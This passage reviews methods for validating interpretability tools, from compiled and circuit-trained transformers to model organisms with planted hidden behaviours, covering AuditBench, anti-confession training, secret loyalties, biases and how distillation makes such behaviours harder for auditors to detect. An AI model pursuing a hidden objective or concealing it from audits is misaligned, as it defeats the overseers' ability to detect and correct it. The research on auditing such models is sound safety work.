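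Compiled models look little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has a separate place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to pack many variables into the same dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training them to compress their activations. The model that counts "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 and still did its task. A compressed sorting model was also almost always right, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. It stored each number's target position differently, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not a full validation.

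### Networks trained to follow a prescribed circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train the network but force it to keep to the program. While the network processes one input, they replace the activations of one component with those it would have for another input. They make the matching swap in the program and penalise the network if the two outputs differ. They also swap components that have no role in the program, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the intended circuit (the set of components and connections meant to carry out the task) also affected the output.

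The collection has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention, did poorly, but a version that borrows from Integrated Gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

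The training may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. ACDC instead identifies circuits by intervening on the network, which is also how the training created them. The circuits are slightly uncertain too. When the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

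### A benchmark with one known circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is closer to current practice but has less ground truth. Its four tasks use sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One of its five models has a known circuit, trained into it in the style of *InterpBench*. The other four are ordinary language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters.

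For the ordinary models, the benchmark uses a kind of deletion test. Let m(C) measure how strongly the model favours the right answer over the answer to an altered question when only the circuit C works normally, while all other components take their activations from the altered question. With N for the full model and ∅ for an empty circuit,

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit scores 1 and C scores 4, the faithfulness of C is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components which work against the right answer might score 6, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures, each averaged over circuits of different sizes. One rewards values above 1, which suits people looking for the components that help with the task. The other penalises any distance from 1, because a circuit that does better than the model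 doesn't describe the model accurately.

Unlike a black patch on an X-ray, borrowed activations are values that each component would really produce. But the model may never produce them together with the circuit's own activations.

Methods based on attribution and on learned masks found the best circuits. A second set of tests measured how well methods locate a given concept in a model. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples that differ in the concept, did best. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features intended to be interpretable, did no better than the model's raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on some of these results. Combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating concepts.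 For the four ordinary models, these are gains in measured faithfulness, since nobody knows the true circuits.

### Planted behaviours

Larger models do too much for anyone to prescribe their circuits, so researchers instead train them to have a known behaviour, usually an unwanted or odd one. They call the result a model organism. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained one to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Teams that did not know about this objective identified it, partly by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active.

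One such model can't support a general conclusion about tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models covering 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigating language model had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour.

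With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second model writes varied openings, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text. The tool reached 83% to 87% on models trained with documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained with conversations and the stronger training against confession. On the easiest models, tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. However, one of these tools, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

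Part of what these tools find may be a by-product of how the behaviour was planted. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a research note by a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined the smaller AuditBench models trained with documents. Of 18,584 texts the models wrote, 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or company from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of the texts with such mentions, 41% had no reason to mention either, and about half of these also presented the hidden behaviour as documented fact. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour by itself would have no such documents to repeat.

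In the comments, someone who had worked on AuditBench replied that its main results come from the larger models. Members of another team reported a tool that searches for texts to which a model with a planted behaviour assigns a much higher probability than a trusted model does. On AuditBench, it detected 73% of the behaviours on average, more than any tool in the original study. They regard this as a problem with the test models, since a future deceptive model would not reveal its behaviour in this way.

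### One behaviour, planted seven ways

AuditBench varied the training but did not match the models for how often they showed the behaviour, so a tool may do better on some models simply because their behaviour is stronger. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained 61 models and matched them for this frequency. Each has about one billion parameters and is based on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3. One family of models states false facts about baking cakes (an oven at 450°F, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract), another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines in military discussions.

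The simplest ways to plant these behaviours add a training step to a finished model. The researchers used three kinds of material:

- transcripts of answers that show the behaviour
- documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey it indirectly
- pairs of answers, of which the model learns to prefer the one that shows it

They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six methods. In the seventh, they added such pairs to OLMo's original preference training data, making up less than 2.5% of the total. This integrated method is meant to resemble how a model might pick up a habit by accident.

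Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training so that models in the same family showed the behaviour at similar rates. They also checked that it rarely appeared in answers on other subjects. Then they tried to find it with four techniques, each of which used the difference in activations between the trained model and an earlier version without the behaviour:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
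- Activation steering adds the average difference to the model's activations while it writes, which can exaggerate the planted behaviour.
- The logit lens applies the model's final word-predicting step to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for changes in how successive layers represent information.

For the first two, a language model that did not know the behaviour had to guess it from the results. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words, which is an easier task.

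The table covers the OLMo models. For each family, it shows how often the model exhibited the behaviour on suitable prompts and how much probability the logit lens assigned to relevant words at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Cake: behaviour rate | Cake: lens | Italian food: behaviour rate | Italian food: lens | Submarines: behaviour rate | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
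| Integrated pairs | 30.6% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Pairs, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Pairs alone | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.88% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.10% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.09% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.12% | – | – |
| Documents alone | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.04% | – | – |

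In the submarine family, the lens score varies by a factor of 20, and the model that mentioned submarines most often has the lowest score. Testing only the submarine model trained with transcripts alone would have made the logit lens look excellent. The order is quite different in the other families, where training with transcripts gives some of the lowest scores. Many of the small values are probably noise, since they are no higher than the scores the researchers got when they searched models for another family's behaviour. Two submarine models are missing because they were too easy, as a language model could often guess the behaviour from their ordinary answers.

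The integrated method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every family, though not for the logit lens on Italian food. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with oracles, it clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, so random variation in training does not explain most of the differences.

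### Learning the habit from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled models. They trained a clean model of one type, for example Gemma, on answers written by an OLMo model with a planted behaviour. They matched most of these students to their teachers on how often the behaviour appeared.

Oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models and 16.3% on their students. For students of teachers trained on pairs, the figure was only 5.6%. The researchers suggest that training material written to convey a behaviour has an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't acquire that trace. But distillation does not always hide a behaviour. Oracles could easily identify it in some students of models that had merely been following written instructions.

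Access to the model without the behaviour improved all of these scores. In the final layer of the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens gave relevant words a probability of 68.7% when applied to the difference between the two models, but only about 0.001% when applied to the trained model by itself. The developer of a commercial model often has no version without the unwanted habit to compare against, because the habit may develop gradually along with everything else the model learns.

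The models are small and their habits harmless, so the size of these effects may differ in a large model with a dangerous aim. Matching how often a behaviour appears also leaves other differences. In *The model organism lottery*, a summary of an earlier version with 54 models, the researchers suspect that the training methods still produce behaviours that differ in ways their measure misses. A behaviour that is hard to find is not necessarily natural, and nobody has measured how visible these habits would be in a model that had acquired them by accident.

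### Criteria for a realistic test model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking test models before using them to judge tools. They have three criteria:

1. The model shows the behaviour reliably when something triggers it, and rarely otherwise.
2. It keeps the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
3. Its written reasoning and its activations on unrelated text look like those of the original model.

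Many published models meet only the first requirement. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. Their conversational quality was 86% of the original model's, and their score for natural reasoning was 47%. Retraining them on preference pairs repaired much of the damage.

The evidence is mixed on whether damaged models are easier to interpret. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens found behaviours more easily in those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with a planted bias about patients' gender, age or race. For gender, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in models that had kept more conversational ability (a correlation of −0.40). For race, it revealed more in models that had kept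 more medical accuracy (0.49). These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage itself causes a tool to succeed or fail.

They recommend training on preference pairs, avoiding added chat data unless there is another reason for it, and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

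In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as before, but lowering q further eventually removed too much of it. Moving towards the original model also restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning look more natural.

The third criterion can bias a comparison of tools. Wang and colleagues measure the naturalness of activations by checking whether one technique can read the planted behaviour from them. If researchers keep only models on which that technique fails, similar techniques will do badly partly because of the selection. Closeness to the original model is also only a stand-in for realism, since a model that goes wrong during ordinary training may change in other ways.

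Planted behaviours can thus be easier to find than natural ones, and a high score may partly reflect how they were planted. A tool that succeeds on only one kind of training may be detecting traces of that training rather than the behaviour. The safest use of model organisms is therefore to test each tool on several versions of the same behaviour, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and to include distilled and integrated versions.
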